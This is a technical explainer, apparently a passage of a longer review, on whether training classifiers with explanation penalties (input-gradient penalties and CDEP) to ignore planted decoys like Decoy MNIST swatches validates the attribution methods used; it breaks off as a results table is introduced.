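# Training models to ignore planted decoys: does it validate the attribution method?

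## Decoys, attribution maps and explanation penalties

An attribution method scores each input feature by its importance to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier the features are pixels, so the scores form a second image, the attribution map, with high values at the pixels the method identifies as the basis for the prediction. Engineers use these maps to find classifiers that reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the example of a network that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays using hospital-specific markers rather than the state of the lungs. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls this a shortcut, meaning that the model bases its decisions on features that correlate with the label in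 the dataset but are irrelevant to the intended task.

Researchers also use attribution maps during training to keep models from learning shortcuts. An annotation called a mask marks which features of an example are irrelevant, and an extra term in the training loss, the explanation penalty, increases with the size of the attributions on those features. To test whether this works, researchers plant a decoy, an irrelevant feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data.

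Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced a widely used test of this kind in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their network scored 96% on test images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. When they trained the same network on images with a decoy, it scored 55% on test images where the decoy no longer matched the digit. When they penalized its attribution on the decoy, accuracy returned to about 96%.

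The three accuracy figures are compatible with two explanations of why the errors disappeared. The attribution method may have been right about the network, in which case the map pointed to the decoy and training removed the errors by suppressing whatever the map pointed to. Alternatively, the penalty may only have been a useful training signal, in that minimizing it changes the model in the wanted direction whether or not it describes the model correctly.

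### How Decoy MNIST works

An MNIST image has 28×28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white). To make Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues placed a uniform gray swatch of 4×4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the swatch has shade 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 comes with a white swatch and a 9 with a dark one of shade 30. The swatch takes up 16 of 784 pixels, about 2% of the image, but in the training images its shade identifies the digit perfectly. The test images form a randomized test set, with swatches whose shades are random and unrelated to the label.

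A classifier that used only the swatch would score 100% in training and about 10% on the randomized test set, the same as guessing among ten digits. The network scored 55%, so it evidently used the shape of the digit as well. Ross and colleagues say this is partly because reading a shade of gray is not trivially simple and recognizing a digit is not very complex. Training accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6% when the decoy was added, so it did not reveal this reliance on the swatch.

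The fall from 96% to 55% is a sign of reliance, the degree to which a model's predictions change when a feature is changed, and it can be seen without an attribution map. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, recommend a check of this kind for every decoy dataset. The check compares two models on the original data, one trained with the decoy and one trained without it. If the first does not do substantially worse, it may never have learned the decoy, in which case a penalty has nothing to remove. Decoy removal, the standard for success in what follows, means that accuracy on the randomized test set recovers to about the level of the model trained without the decoy.

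### Other versions, and why their scores differ

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, used the same corner swatches on FashionMNIST, a harder dataset with ten classes of clothing and accessories. Without a decoy, their network reached 89.1% accuracy.

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of ColorMNIST that gives each digit class its own color in training and inverts the colors at test time. Inversion is a harsher test than randomization because a random color is right one time in ten, whereas an inverted color consistently indicates the wrong class. A classifier that relies on color can therefore score well below chance. The color also lies on the same pixels as the digit, so no mask can separate the two by location.

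Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, enlarged the decoy to fill half the image. One half shows the digit and the other shows a simple color cue that reveals the label during training. The halves swap places at random. At test time the cue matches some other, randomly chosen digit. They made this version because all the penalties they knew of had done equally well on the corner swatches.

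Decoys can also be planted in text. Rieger and colleagues inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones. Idahl and colleagues object that people spot such sentences easily and would rarely meet them in real data. They created their own decoy by deleting every negative review containing the word "movie" from the training data, without changing any sentences. On test reviews with that word, accuracy fell to 47.5%, no better than chance, although the word occurs in fewer than 3.3% of the reviews. The general design is still in use. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes an experiment with a watermark on every training image of the digit 6 and on 20% of the test images, drawn evenly from all classes.

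The table gives the test accuracy of networks trained on decoy data without a penalty. It includes a corner-swatch result from *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025).

| Dataset | Source | Test accuracy without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST, corner swatch | Ross and colleagues | 55% |
| Decoy MNIST, corner swatch | Rieger and colleagues | 60.1% |
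| Decoy MNIST, corner swatch | Ghitu and colleagues | 63.9% |
| Decoy MNIST, corner swatch | Friedrich and colleagues | 78.9% |
| Decoy FashionMNIST, corner swatch | Friedrich and colleagues | 58.3% |
| ColorMNIST, inverted colors | Rieger and colleagues | 0.2% |
| Decoy MNIST, half the image | Heo and colleagues | 15.1% |

The first four rows cover nominally the same task, but their accuracies range from 55% to 79%. Ross and colleagues used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, while Friedrich and colleagues used a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. This difference cannot fully explain the range, because Rieger and colleagues also used a convolutional network and got 60.1%. The measures also differ slightly. Ghitu and colleagues averaged accuracy over groups of test images, and accuracy in their worst group was 22.4%.

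These differences change how much a penalty can achieve. A penalty could recover up to 41 percentage points of accuracy in the experiment by Ross and colleagues, but only 20 in the one by Friedrich and colleagues, whose network reached 98.8% without a decoy. Gains in different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and a fair comparison of two penalties needs the same network, data and test set.

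### Five common attribution methods

The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. A large value at a pixel means that a slight change to that pixel would noticeably change the output. The gradient takes one backward pass through the network to compute, but it describes the model's behavior only very close to the input. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that when the model is very confident, the gradient can be close to zero everywhere, even at pixels that matter.

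Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies this average, feature by feature, by the difference between the input and the baseline. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. However, the scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, regardless of how the network uses it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, confirms that the choice of baseline or path determines which features stand out.

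Convolutional networks allow a coarser approach. The method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) takes the gradient of a class score with respect to the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last. It uses these gradients to weight the maps, then adds them up into one heat map. The heat map has the same resolution as that layer, which is only 14×14 cells in some well-known networks. Grad-CAM requires a convolutional layer, so it does not apply to a fully connected network like that of Ross and colleagues.

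Two further methods need no access to the model's internals. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), perturbs the input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. The linear model's weights serve as the scores. For images, LIME perturbs whole patches of similar neighboring pixels, called superpixels, so the map depends on how an algorithm divides the image. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) studies that dependence.

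Occlusion is simpler still. The procedure in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) is to cover one part of the image after another with a gray square and monitor the classifier's output. Of the five methods, this comes closest to measuring reliance because it changes the input. But the result depends on what replaces the covered pixels. On Decoy MNIST, for example, a square of shade 130 would turn any swatch it covered into the swatch for the digit 5.

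### The general loss

Rieger and colleagues write the loss in a form that leaves the attribution method open. Training looks for the model parameters that minimize

L(f(x), y) + λ · D(a(x), t(x)),

summed over the training examples. The first term is the ordinary prediction error, which compares the model's prediction f(x) with the label y. In the second term, a(x) is the attribution for the input x, t(x) is the target that the annotator wants it to have, and D measures the distance between them. The number λ sets the weight of the second term, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

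For a decoy the target is zero. Let the mask value mᵢ be 1 for every irrelevant feature and 0 for all others. With a squared distance, the penalty on one example becomes

λ · Σᵢ (mᵢ · aᵢ(x))².

On Decoy MNIST, this penalty sums the squared attribution scores of the swatch pixels and ignores all other pixels. Heo and colleagues use this form to describe most methods in the family, with a slight exception for contextual decomposition, the attribution method of Rieger and colleagues. Other researchers have used Grad-CAM as the attribution method, or influence functions, which trace a prediction back to training examples. Friedrich and colleagues explain that the scheme can also be reversed, so that the mask marks the digit and training rewards high attribution there.

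Not every attribution method is practical in this role. Training uses gradient descent, which has to differentiate the attribution with respect to the model's parameters and recompute it at every step. Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds for one LIME explanation on Decoy MNIST and 0.000045 seconds for one input gradient. At those speeds, a single pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take more than a day with LIME and under three seconds with input gradients.

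The formula includes the attribution a(x) but no measure of how much the model relies on the swatch. Minimizing it lowers the swatch's attribution scores, but the predictions may still depend on the swatch. The randomized test set is used to check whether they do.

### Direct and indirect validation

An attribution is faithful if its scores match how much the model relies on each part of the input. It is plausible if it agrees with what people marked as relevant, whether or not the model relies on those parts. After training with an explanation penalty, a map that avoids the swatch is almost guaranteed to be plausible, because the loss penalized attribution to the swatch.

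Direct validation tests an attribution map's faithfulness by comparing it with independent evidence of what the network relies on. Ross and colleagues did this with a small dataset in which each example combines four measurements of an iris flower with thirty from a breast tumor sample. Removing the iris measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the network relied on them. Input gradients gave these measurements high scores, while LIME singled out one feature from the tumor data. This is evidence for input gradients and against LIME, at least for this network, and the test involved no explanation penalty.

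Indirect validation uses the attribution map in training and judges the map by how well the trained model performs. Idahl and colleagues list this as one of four ways to evaluate explanations, and it compares test performance before and after developers use the explanations to correct the model. They call the property it measures utility. Claiming that a map is useful is weaker than claiming that it is faithful. The recovery from 55% to 96% on Decoy MNIST is an example of indirect validation.

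The papers that introduced the penalties assumed that explanations were faithful and did not set out to prove it by removing decoys. Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behavior, then constraining the explanations should change the behavior too. Rieger and colleagues introduce their loss "assuming a truthful explanation method". Ghitu and colleagues doubt this assumption for gradient-based attributions, which can change drastically under imperceptible changes to the input while the prediction stays the same. Treating decoy removal as validation reverses the reasoning of Ross and colleagues, because it infers from the improved behavior that the explanation is faithful.

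## Penalizing input gradients

The explanation penalty of Ross and colleagues uses the input gradient. Their loss has three terms. Let m be the mask of a training example, y its correct class, and p₁ to p_K the probabilities the network assigns to the K classes. Training minimizes

Σ [ −log p_y + λ · Σ_d ( m_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k )² ] + β · Σᵢ θᵢ²,

where the outer sum runs over the training examples, d over the input features and k over the classes, and the θᵢ are the network's parameters.

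### The three terms

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual prediction error for classifiers. It is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The second term, the explanation penalty, adds up the log probabilities of all classes, differentiates the sum with respect to each feature, and squares the result wherever the mask is 1. The third term is weight decay, which keeps all parameters small. Ross and colleagues set β to 0.0001 throughout and λ to 1000 in most experiments.

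Each example has its own mask, which Decoy MNIST requires because the swatch appears in different corners in different images. An example without annotations has a mask of zeros, so it contributes only its prediction error to the loss. A mask of ones penalizes the whole input gradient, which is close to double backpropagation, a method Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced in 1992 to improve generalization. Double backpropagation has an effect similar to training on slightly noisy inputs.

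The loss could instead reward large gradients on the relevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against this because the gradient at a relevant feature should often be small. If a network classifies an image as a 7 with high confidence, changing one pixel of the 7 should hardly affect its output. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient at such a pixel should be, whereas the gradient at an irrelevant pixel should be zero.

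They also considered deleting the masked features or replacing them with other values. Deletion assumes that the masks are exact, and masks drawn by people may not be. Under a penalty, the network can still use a wrongly masked feature if this reduces the prediction error enough. Replacement requires a rule for choosing sensible substitutes, which differs between images, text and tables, while penalizing the gradient requires no such rule.

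Training with this loss requires the gradient of a gradient. For example, a model with a single feature x and output w·x has input gradient w, so the penalty is λw². To reduce the penalty, training uses its derivative with respect to w, 2λw, to move w toward zero. In a deep network, the input gradient depends on the weights of every layer, so the software computes the input gradient with one backward pass and then differentiates it with respect to all parameters. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that penalties of this kind slightly more than doubled the training time per batch.

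### What the penalty measures

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The log probability of class k is therefore z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j), and its gradient is

∇ log p_k = ∇z_k − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j.

Adding this up over all K classes gives the quantity that the penalty squares:

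Σ_k ∇z_k − K · Σ_k p_k ∇z_k = Σ_k (1 − K·p_k) ∇z_k.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, and the weights depend on how confident the prediction is. If the network assigns every class the same probability, p_k = 1/K, then every weight is zero and the penalty vanishes, however strongly the logits respond to the decoy.

Suppose a network that classifies ten digits gives its chosen digit a probability of nearly 1. The weights are then about −9 for that digit and +1 for each of the others. If the network instead gives the chosen digit 55% and the others 5% each, the weights are −4.5 and +0.5. The sum is then half as large, and the squared penalty a quarter as large, even if the logits respond to the swatch as before. But if the chosen digit is correct, the prediction error (cross-entropy) rises from about 0 to 0.60.

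A network can therefore reduce the penalty by making less confident predictions. Ross and Doshi-Velez call the penalized quantity "certainty sensitivity" because, up to a constant factor, it is the rate at which the network's predictions move away from complete uncertainty as the input changes. They found that networks trained with gradient penalties assigned higher probabilities to the classes they did not predict. This is only indirect evidence about Decoy MNIST, because those networks were penalized for the gradient of the correct class's log probability alone, with respect to all pixels.

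Lower certainty cannot by itself explain why accuracy recovered. Dividing all logits by two makes a network less certain and reduces the penalty, but the highest logit stays the highest, so no prediction changes. Accuracy rose from 55% to 96%, so the network must have changed its top-ranked class on many images. Lower certainty could still have helped indirectly. When the network remains uncertain about an image, that image continues to produce a prediction error, and training to reduce this error pushes the network to learn the shape of the digit as well.

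The choice of what to differentiate also matters. With two classes, the gradient of each obvious candidate equals the gradient of the log-odds, z₁ − z₂, multiplied by a factor that depends only on p, the probability of the predicted class. The table gives the size of this factor.

| Quantity differentiated | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability, p | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
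| Log of the predicted probability, log p | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Sum of log probabilities, log p + log(1 − p) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

A network could reduce a penalty on either of the first two quantities by becoming more certain, which the cross-entropy already encourages. Only the summed version remains large on confidently classified examples, which make up most of the examples after training. Ross and colleagues chose it because, in practice, penalizing log probabilities worked best and summing over classes was slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone, although the two were comparable. They suspected that the predicted-class version was less stable because it jumps where the predicted class changes.

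When there are more than two classes, opposite effects can cancel in the sum. Suppose a network is sure that an image shows a 5. If brightening a swatch pixel raises the logit for 4 and lowers the logit for 6 by the same amount, the sum does not change and the penalty at that pixel is zero.

The penalty applies to the gradient of the summed log probabilities, but many of the maps that Ross and colleagues display show the gradient of the predicted probability. With two classes, these gradients differ only by a common factor, so the maps show the same pattern, but with ten digits they can highlight different pixels. If recovered accuracy on Decoy MNIST validated an attribution, it would most directly validate the penalized gradient.

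### Setting the strength of the penalty

Engineers usually choose a setting like λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. This fails here because the validation data normally contain the same decoy as the training data, so engineers would choose a value that lets the network use the decoy.

Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the explanation penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large. In their tests, accuracy was highest in this range and changed little even when one term was ten times the other. Applying this heuristic doesn't require data without the decoy, but checking that it works does.

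When λ is much too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible next to the penalty and the network does no better than random guessing, as expected from the formula. A network that gives each digit a probability of 10% for every image has a penalty of exactly zero and a cross-entropy of only 2.30. With a large enough λ, its total loss is lower than that of any useful classifier whose gradient on the swatch is not quite zero.

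*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018), a master's thesis that extends this work, describes another failure on a simple two-feature problem. When the gradient penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, training began to find areas of the input space, usually near the edges of the training data, where it could make the gradient zero.

### The experiments of 2017

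Ross and colleagues first tried the penalty on a dataset they called Toy Color. Its images have 5×5 pixels in four possible colors and fall into two classes. In the first class, the four corner pixels all have the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colors. In the second class, neither is true. A network can therefore classify every image correctly by checking only the corners or only the top row.

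Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule whatever its random starting weights, according to both input gradients and LIME. When the researchers masked the corners, the large gradients moved to the top row. This required annotations on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 examples, or 0.2%, were enough if every training batch included them. Only about half of random batches of 256 would contain any of those 50, so the penalty would often be absent. The change was gradual, and over a wide range of settings the network used a mixture of both rules.

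Toy Color is weak evidence that the gradients were right, because the gradients themselves were used to determine which rule the network followed. Accuracy could not show which rule it followed, since both rules give the same answer on every image. An independent check would need images that satisfy only one of the rules.

A mask can help even when there is no decoy to remove. On the same dataset, a network trained with a mask on everything except the corners reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Masking the corners instead reduced accuracy on small datasets. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, because four corners can match in only 4 ways while three pixels can all have different colors in 24 ways. The mask supplied information about where to look, so the saving in data is due as much to the annotation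 as to the attribution method.

Iris-Cancer, the combination of flower and tumor measurements, is a better test. It has only 100 examples, so Ross and colleagues averaged over 350 random splits into training and test data. With a penalty on the iris features, removing them from the test data left accuracy almost exactly the same, instead of lowering it from 92% to 81%.

This comparison does not use the gradients, and it shows that the penalty removed most or all of the network's reliance on the iris features. Because the gradients had also identified these features before the penalty, Iris-Cancer is the case where the attribution best matches the effect of constraining it. It is also a favorable case for gradients, since the features are continuous measurements, for which Ross and colleagues expect gradients to perform best. They also say the dataset may be a pathological case for LIME.

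The recovery on Decoy MNIST depended on a mask marking the swatch in each training image. Before the penalty, input gradients and LIME agreed about the swatch. In one example, where the network mistook a 7 for a 3, both methods highlighted the corner. But the people who planted the swatches made the masks without using either method. The experiment shows that reducing the gradient at known decoy pixels made the network stop using them, but it does not test whether a gradient map would have found those pixels.

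Ghitu and colleagues repeated the Decoy MNIST experiment using a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The 2017 loss raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 92.2%, and accuracy in the worst group of test images from 22.4% to 85.4%. Their best new method reached 97.0% on average and 94.7% in the worst group with the same network, so the 2017 loss had not removed all of the decoy's effect.

They also found that weight decay mattered more than expected. When they kept it fixed, varying the share of training images with masks hardly changed the accuracy of the 2017 method. Accuracy fell quickly when they moved weight decay away from its best value, and also when they reduced it in proportion to the share of masks. They suspect that in many earlier methods weight decay either accounts for most of the benefit or is indispensable. One reason they give is that it smooths the network, so a gradient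 that is small at a training image also stays small nearby.

Weight decay alone cannot explain the original result, because the network that scored 55% had the same weight decay as the one that recovered. But the two terms may have worked only in combination. If so, the recovered accuracy would be weaker evidence for the attribution method, because the recovery would be partly due to a term that involves no attribution.

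### Penalizing what the previous model relied on

All of these experiments require someone to know which features are irrelevant. Ross and colleagues also propose a procedure called find-another-explanation, which creates the masks automatically. It starts with a network trained without a penalty and computes the input gradient for every training example. In each example, it masks the features whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest one. It then trains a second network with these masks, adds the features with that network's largest gradients to the masks, trains a third network, and so on.

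The researchers often set c to 0.67, which tended to select 2% to 5% of the features. That is 16 to 39 pixels in an MNIST image, while a swatch has 16. The procedure stops when accuracy falls or when the maps stop changing. An expert then inspects the networks and decides which one uses the best reasons.

On Toy Color, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third network's accuracy fell to random guessing when it was penalized for using either. The penalty may have blocked both rules, but λ was 1,000,000 by then, and a penalty that large can ruin a network on its own. Ross and colleagues therefore warn that the accuracy figure may be misleading and put more weight on the fact that the maps stopped changing.

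On Iris-Cancer, the first network had high training accuracy and low test accuracy. The later ones had lower training accuracy, higher test accuracy and smaller gradients on the iris features. The results were less clear for posts from two online discussion groups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

On Decoy MNIST, one round of masking was enough to recover the accuracy of a network trained without the decoy. This is stronger evidence for input gradients than the experiment with hand-made masks, because here the gradient map was used to locate the swatch. If the map had highlighted other pixels, the penalty on the second network would have applied to the wrong ones. The exact location may not have mattered, however. A control with masks of the same size on randomly chosen pixels would show how much of the recovery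 comes from penalizing gradients in general.

In later rounds the gradients spread more evenly over the image and often followed the strokes of the digits, but by the last round some networks had partly returned to using the swatches. A likely reason is that the masks only grow. Once they cover much of the digit, the penalty also discourages using the digit's shape, and the swatch regains its advantage as an easy cue. Another possibility is that some swatch pixels fell below the cutoff and never entered the masks. In either case, a later network is not necessarily better than an earlier one, and the procedure does not identify the best. The randomized test set can identify it on Decoy MNIST, but a developer who does not know about a decoy would have no such test set.

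The procedure can also fail at the first step. The 2017 paper states that once accuracy falls or the maps stop changing, the series has covered the space of possible models. Ross later weakened this to "may have" and gave a counterexample with two features that are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature alone can separate the classes, but the first network usually learns a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both features then have large gradients everywhere, so the mask immediately covers the entire input. This makes the penalty on the second network uniform, so it doesn't push the network toward either feature.

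His solution is to train several networks at once and penalize the similarity of their input gradients, measured by the squared cosine of the angle between them. On the two-feature example, this produced one network that used the first feature and another that used the second. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) explain why this works in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*. For two networks f and g, moving the input a small step ε in the direction that increases g fastest changes the output of f by about ε · ∇f · ∇g. This is zero if the gradients are at right angles, so each network is insensitive to the small change that affects the other most. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, so a network cannot reduce the penalty just by shrinking its outputs.

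They tested the method by training on the half of each dataset closest to the origin and testing on the other half. They measured the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On a dataset of radar signals, this probability was 0.87 for networks that differed only in their random starting weights and 0.96 for networks trained with the method. On a dataset of sonar signals, it was 0.81 for both. Pushing networks toward different gradients thus improved predictions on unfamiliar data only for some datasets.

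### In what sense input gradients are faithful

Ross and colleagues' reasoning applies only if the explanations are faithful. They consider input gradients to meet this condition, calling them "necessarily faithful to the model".

For very small changes, this is true by definition. If δ is a small change to the input x, a smooth output f satisfies

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ,

and the approximation improves as δ shrinks. A pixel with a gradient of zero has almost no effect on the output when its brightness changes very slightly. LIME offers no such guarantee, because its linear model can fit the samples poorly.

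Reliance on the swatch involves much larger changes. The shades of neighboring digits differ by 25 on a scale of 255, and those of 0 and 9 differ by 225. A gradient computed at one shade does not show what the network would do at another. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest the name "first-order explanations", since the gradient is only a linear approximation of the model. They also concede that the gradient can vanish when the network is confident, which makes it worse than other methods at capturing which parts of an image are salient. In their Decoy MNIST example, LIME was better at showing that the main part of the digit mattered. Ross later named the local nature of gradients as one of the main limitations of gradient-based methods.

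They nevertheless argue that gradients are exactly what is needed to constrain the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, because the gradient is perpendicular to it. But the gradient at a point is perpendicular to the surface of constant output through that point, which is the decision boundary only if the point lies on the boundary. With two classes, the summed log probabilities have a gradient of zero on the boundary, as the table above shows for p = 0.5. The penalty therefore acts mainly on examples the network classifies confidently and moves the boundary only indirectly.

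If gradients are faithful only locally, a small gradient on the swatch in the training images guarantees only that slight changes of shade have little effect there. A network can have a zero gradient at a pixel and still rely on it. The randomized test set covers larger changes, because its swatches take shades from the whole scale regardless of the digit. Recovered accuracy on those images supports the conclusion in Ross's thesis that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions". That conclusion is about the effect of training, and it could be true even if the gradient map poorly described what the network had relied on before.

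## Penalizing contextual decomposition scores

The penalty on input gradients has no effect on a training image where the gradient at the decoy is already zero, even if the network would respond to a larger change in the decoy. Contextual decomposition is an attribution method that uses feature values instead of derivatives. It splits the network's output into β, the contribution of a chosen group of features, and γ, the remainder.

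Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed the method for LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. Their β covers what a phrase contributes by itself, while γ covers everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to other networks, including convolutional ones. Rieger and colleagues then used it to build an explanation penalty, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP).

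### How the decomposition works

The algorithm first splits the input into β₀, which holds the values of the chosen features and zeros everywhere else, and γ₀, which holds the values of all other features. It then passes both parts through the network one layer at a time. After each layer i, βᵢ and γᵢ add up to the layer's true output.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. The multiplication is easy to divide, because W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. The bias comes from neither part of the input, so Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two products:

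βᵢ = Wβᵢ₋₁ + b · |Wβᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

γᵢ = Wγᵢ₋₁ + b · |Wγᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

The two fractions add up to 1, so the sum includes the full bias. Convolutional layers follow the same rule at every position in the image.

Most image classifiers also contain ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Here the algorithm applies the ReLU to β alone and assigns the rest of the output to γ:

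βᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

γᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁ + γᵢ₋₁) − ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small area of its input. The algorithm finds the position where β + γ is largest and takes both β and γ from there. At the end of the network, β and γ each have one number per class, and they sum to the logits. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

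### Where it disagrees with the gradient

In a simple example, a ReLU unit has no bias and two inputs. The core input, which stands for the digit, is 1 and has a weight of −5. The decoy input is 2 and has a weight of 2. The weighted sum is −5 + 4 = −1, so the unit outputs 0. A tiny change to either input leaves the sum negative, so both gradients are zero. But with the decoy as the chosen group, contextual decomposition gives β = ReLU(4) = 4 and γ = 0 − 4 = −4.

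A gradient penalty on this unit would be zero and would not change the decoy's weight, whereas a penalty on β would reduce that weight. Reducing it may be useful, because the unit responds to the decoy under other conditions. If the decoy input rises from 2 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1, and if the core input falls to 0, the output rises to 4. On the original inputs, though, the output is 0 with or without the decoy. The score of 4 is the output the decoy would produce alone.

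Reversing the signs of both weights produces the opposite disagreement. Removing the decoy would now raise the unit's output from 1 to 5. The gradient at the decoy is −2, but β is zero because ReLU(−4) = 0.

| | Decoy excites the unit | Decoy suppresses the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Core input × weight | 1 × −5 | 1 × 5 |
| Decoy input × weight | 2 × 2 | 2 × −2 |
| Output | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the decoy | 0 | −2 |
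| β of the decoy | 4 | 0 |
| Output with the decoy set to zero | 0 | 5 |

The two penalties therefore constrain different things, and a network may satisfy either one while still relying on the decoy. It can satisfy the gradient penalty by keeping units that respond to the decoy switched off on the training images, and the penalty on β by using the decoy only to suppress units.

In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, with no biases, γ never enters the formula for β, so β equals what the network would output if every feature outside the group were zero. Singh and colleagues call this procedure "build-up", the reverse of occlusion, which removes the group and keeps the rest. They compared contextual decomposition with both procedures on a large image classifier and found similar activations in the early layers but visible differences in the later ones.

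Biases are one source of those differences. Suppose a unit adds up the redness of 100 pixels, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 1, and has a bias of −3, so its output is 97. One red pixel alone would give ReLU(1 − 3) = 0, so the pixel's build-up score is zero. Contextual decomposition assigns the pixel only a hundredth of the bias, so its β is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97.

### Evidence from before the penalty

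β and γ add up to the true output under any rule that assigns the remainder to γ, so the correct total is no evidence that β is right. Singh and colleagues first used a different rule for ReLUs, which averages each part's contribution over both orders in which the parts could be added. In the example with the excited unit, that rule gives the decoy 2 and the core −2, which also add up to zero.

They dropped the averaging rule because, on large image classifiers, it gave extremely high scores to areas that should not have influenced the classification. They also split the bias proportionally because this made the heat maps less noisy. They based both choices on how sensible the maps looked, which is a test of plausibility. The changes made little difference on their smaller networks for MNIST and film reviews.

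The original evidence for contextual decomposition also mostly concerns plausibility. Murdoch and colleagues compared its scores for single words with the weights of a logistic regression, a simpler model whose weights are easy to read. On film reviews the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and at most 0.51 for three other methods. On Yelp reviews it was 0.52, below the best competitor's 0.56. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition was the only method that gave "favorite" a positive score. But an LSTM could treat a word differently from both a logistic regression and a human reader, and a faithful attribution would then differ from the regression's weights and the reader's judgment.

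*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) reports a simulation that comes closer to direct validation. The researchers generated random signals and labeled each by the strength of a single frequency. They trained a network on these data and checked whether each attribution method ranked that frequency highest. Over 500 simulated datasets, the error rate was 0.4% for contextual decomposition and 4.2% for Integrated Gradients. The simulation did not involve an explanation penalty. It assumes that the network learned the rule that generated the labels, and the researchers describe simulations as a weaker form of reality check.

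### The loss

CDEP minimizes

Σᵢ Σ_c −y_{i,c} log f(xᵢ)_c + λ Σᵢ Σ_S ‖β(x_{i,S}) − t_{i,S}‖₁.

The first term is the cross-entropy, summed over training examples i and classes c. In the second term, S runs over the feature groups marked in the example, β(x_{i,S}) is the group's score, and t_{i,S} is the target for that score. The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. Rieger and colleagues first apply a softmax to the scores to make them easier to compare with the targets.

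CDEP scores the 16 pixels of a swatch as one group, whereas the gradient penalty squares the gradient at each pixel separately. If a unit has weight +1 on half of those pixels and −1 on the other half, a uniform swatch of any shade adds nothing to its input. The group's β is therefore zero, but the gradient penalty is positive as long as the unit is active and affects the prediction. The group score is more accurate here, at least for swatches of a single shade. The unit would respond to the pixels if they varied independently.

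CDEP computes β during the forward pass, with the same kinds of operations that produce the logits. Because β is not a derivative, training can use one ordinary backward pass, whereas the penalty on input gradients requires the gradient of a gradient. In the example with the excited unit, β = 2w for any positive decoy weight w, so the derivative of β with respect to w is 2.

The forward computation also saves memory when engineers adapt a pre-trained network by freezing its early layers and training only the last few, because they do not need to store the frozen layers' activations and gradients. Rieger and colleagues report that some gradient-based penalties required too much memory for their largest dataset.

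CDEP's advantage disappears on a small network. One pass through the Decoy MNIST training data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 seconds with the gradient penalty and 17.1 seconds with CDEP. CDEP also used about 50% more memory than the gradient penalty. For Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, an early version of the paper gives 821 seconds per pass, while the later version gives 17.8 seconds.

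### Results on the two digit datasets

Rieger and colleagues tested all three penalties with the same convolutional network on Decoy MNIST and ColorMNIST. The table gives test accuracy.

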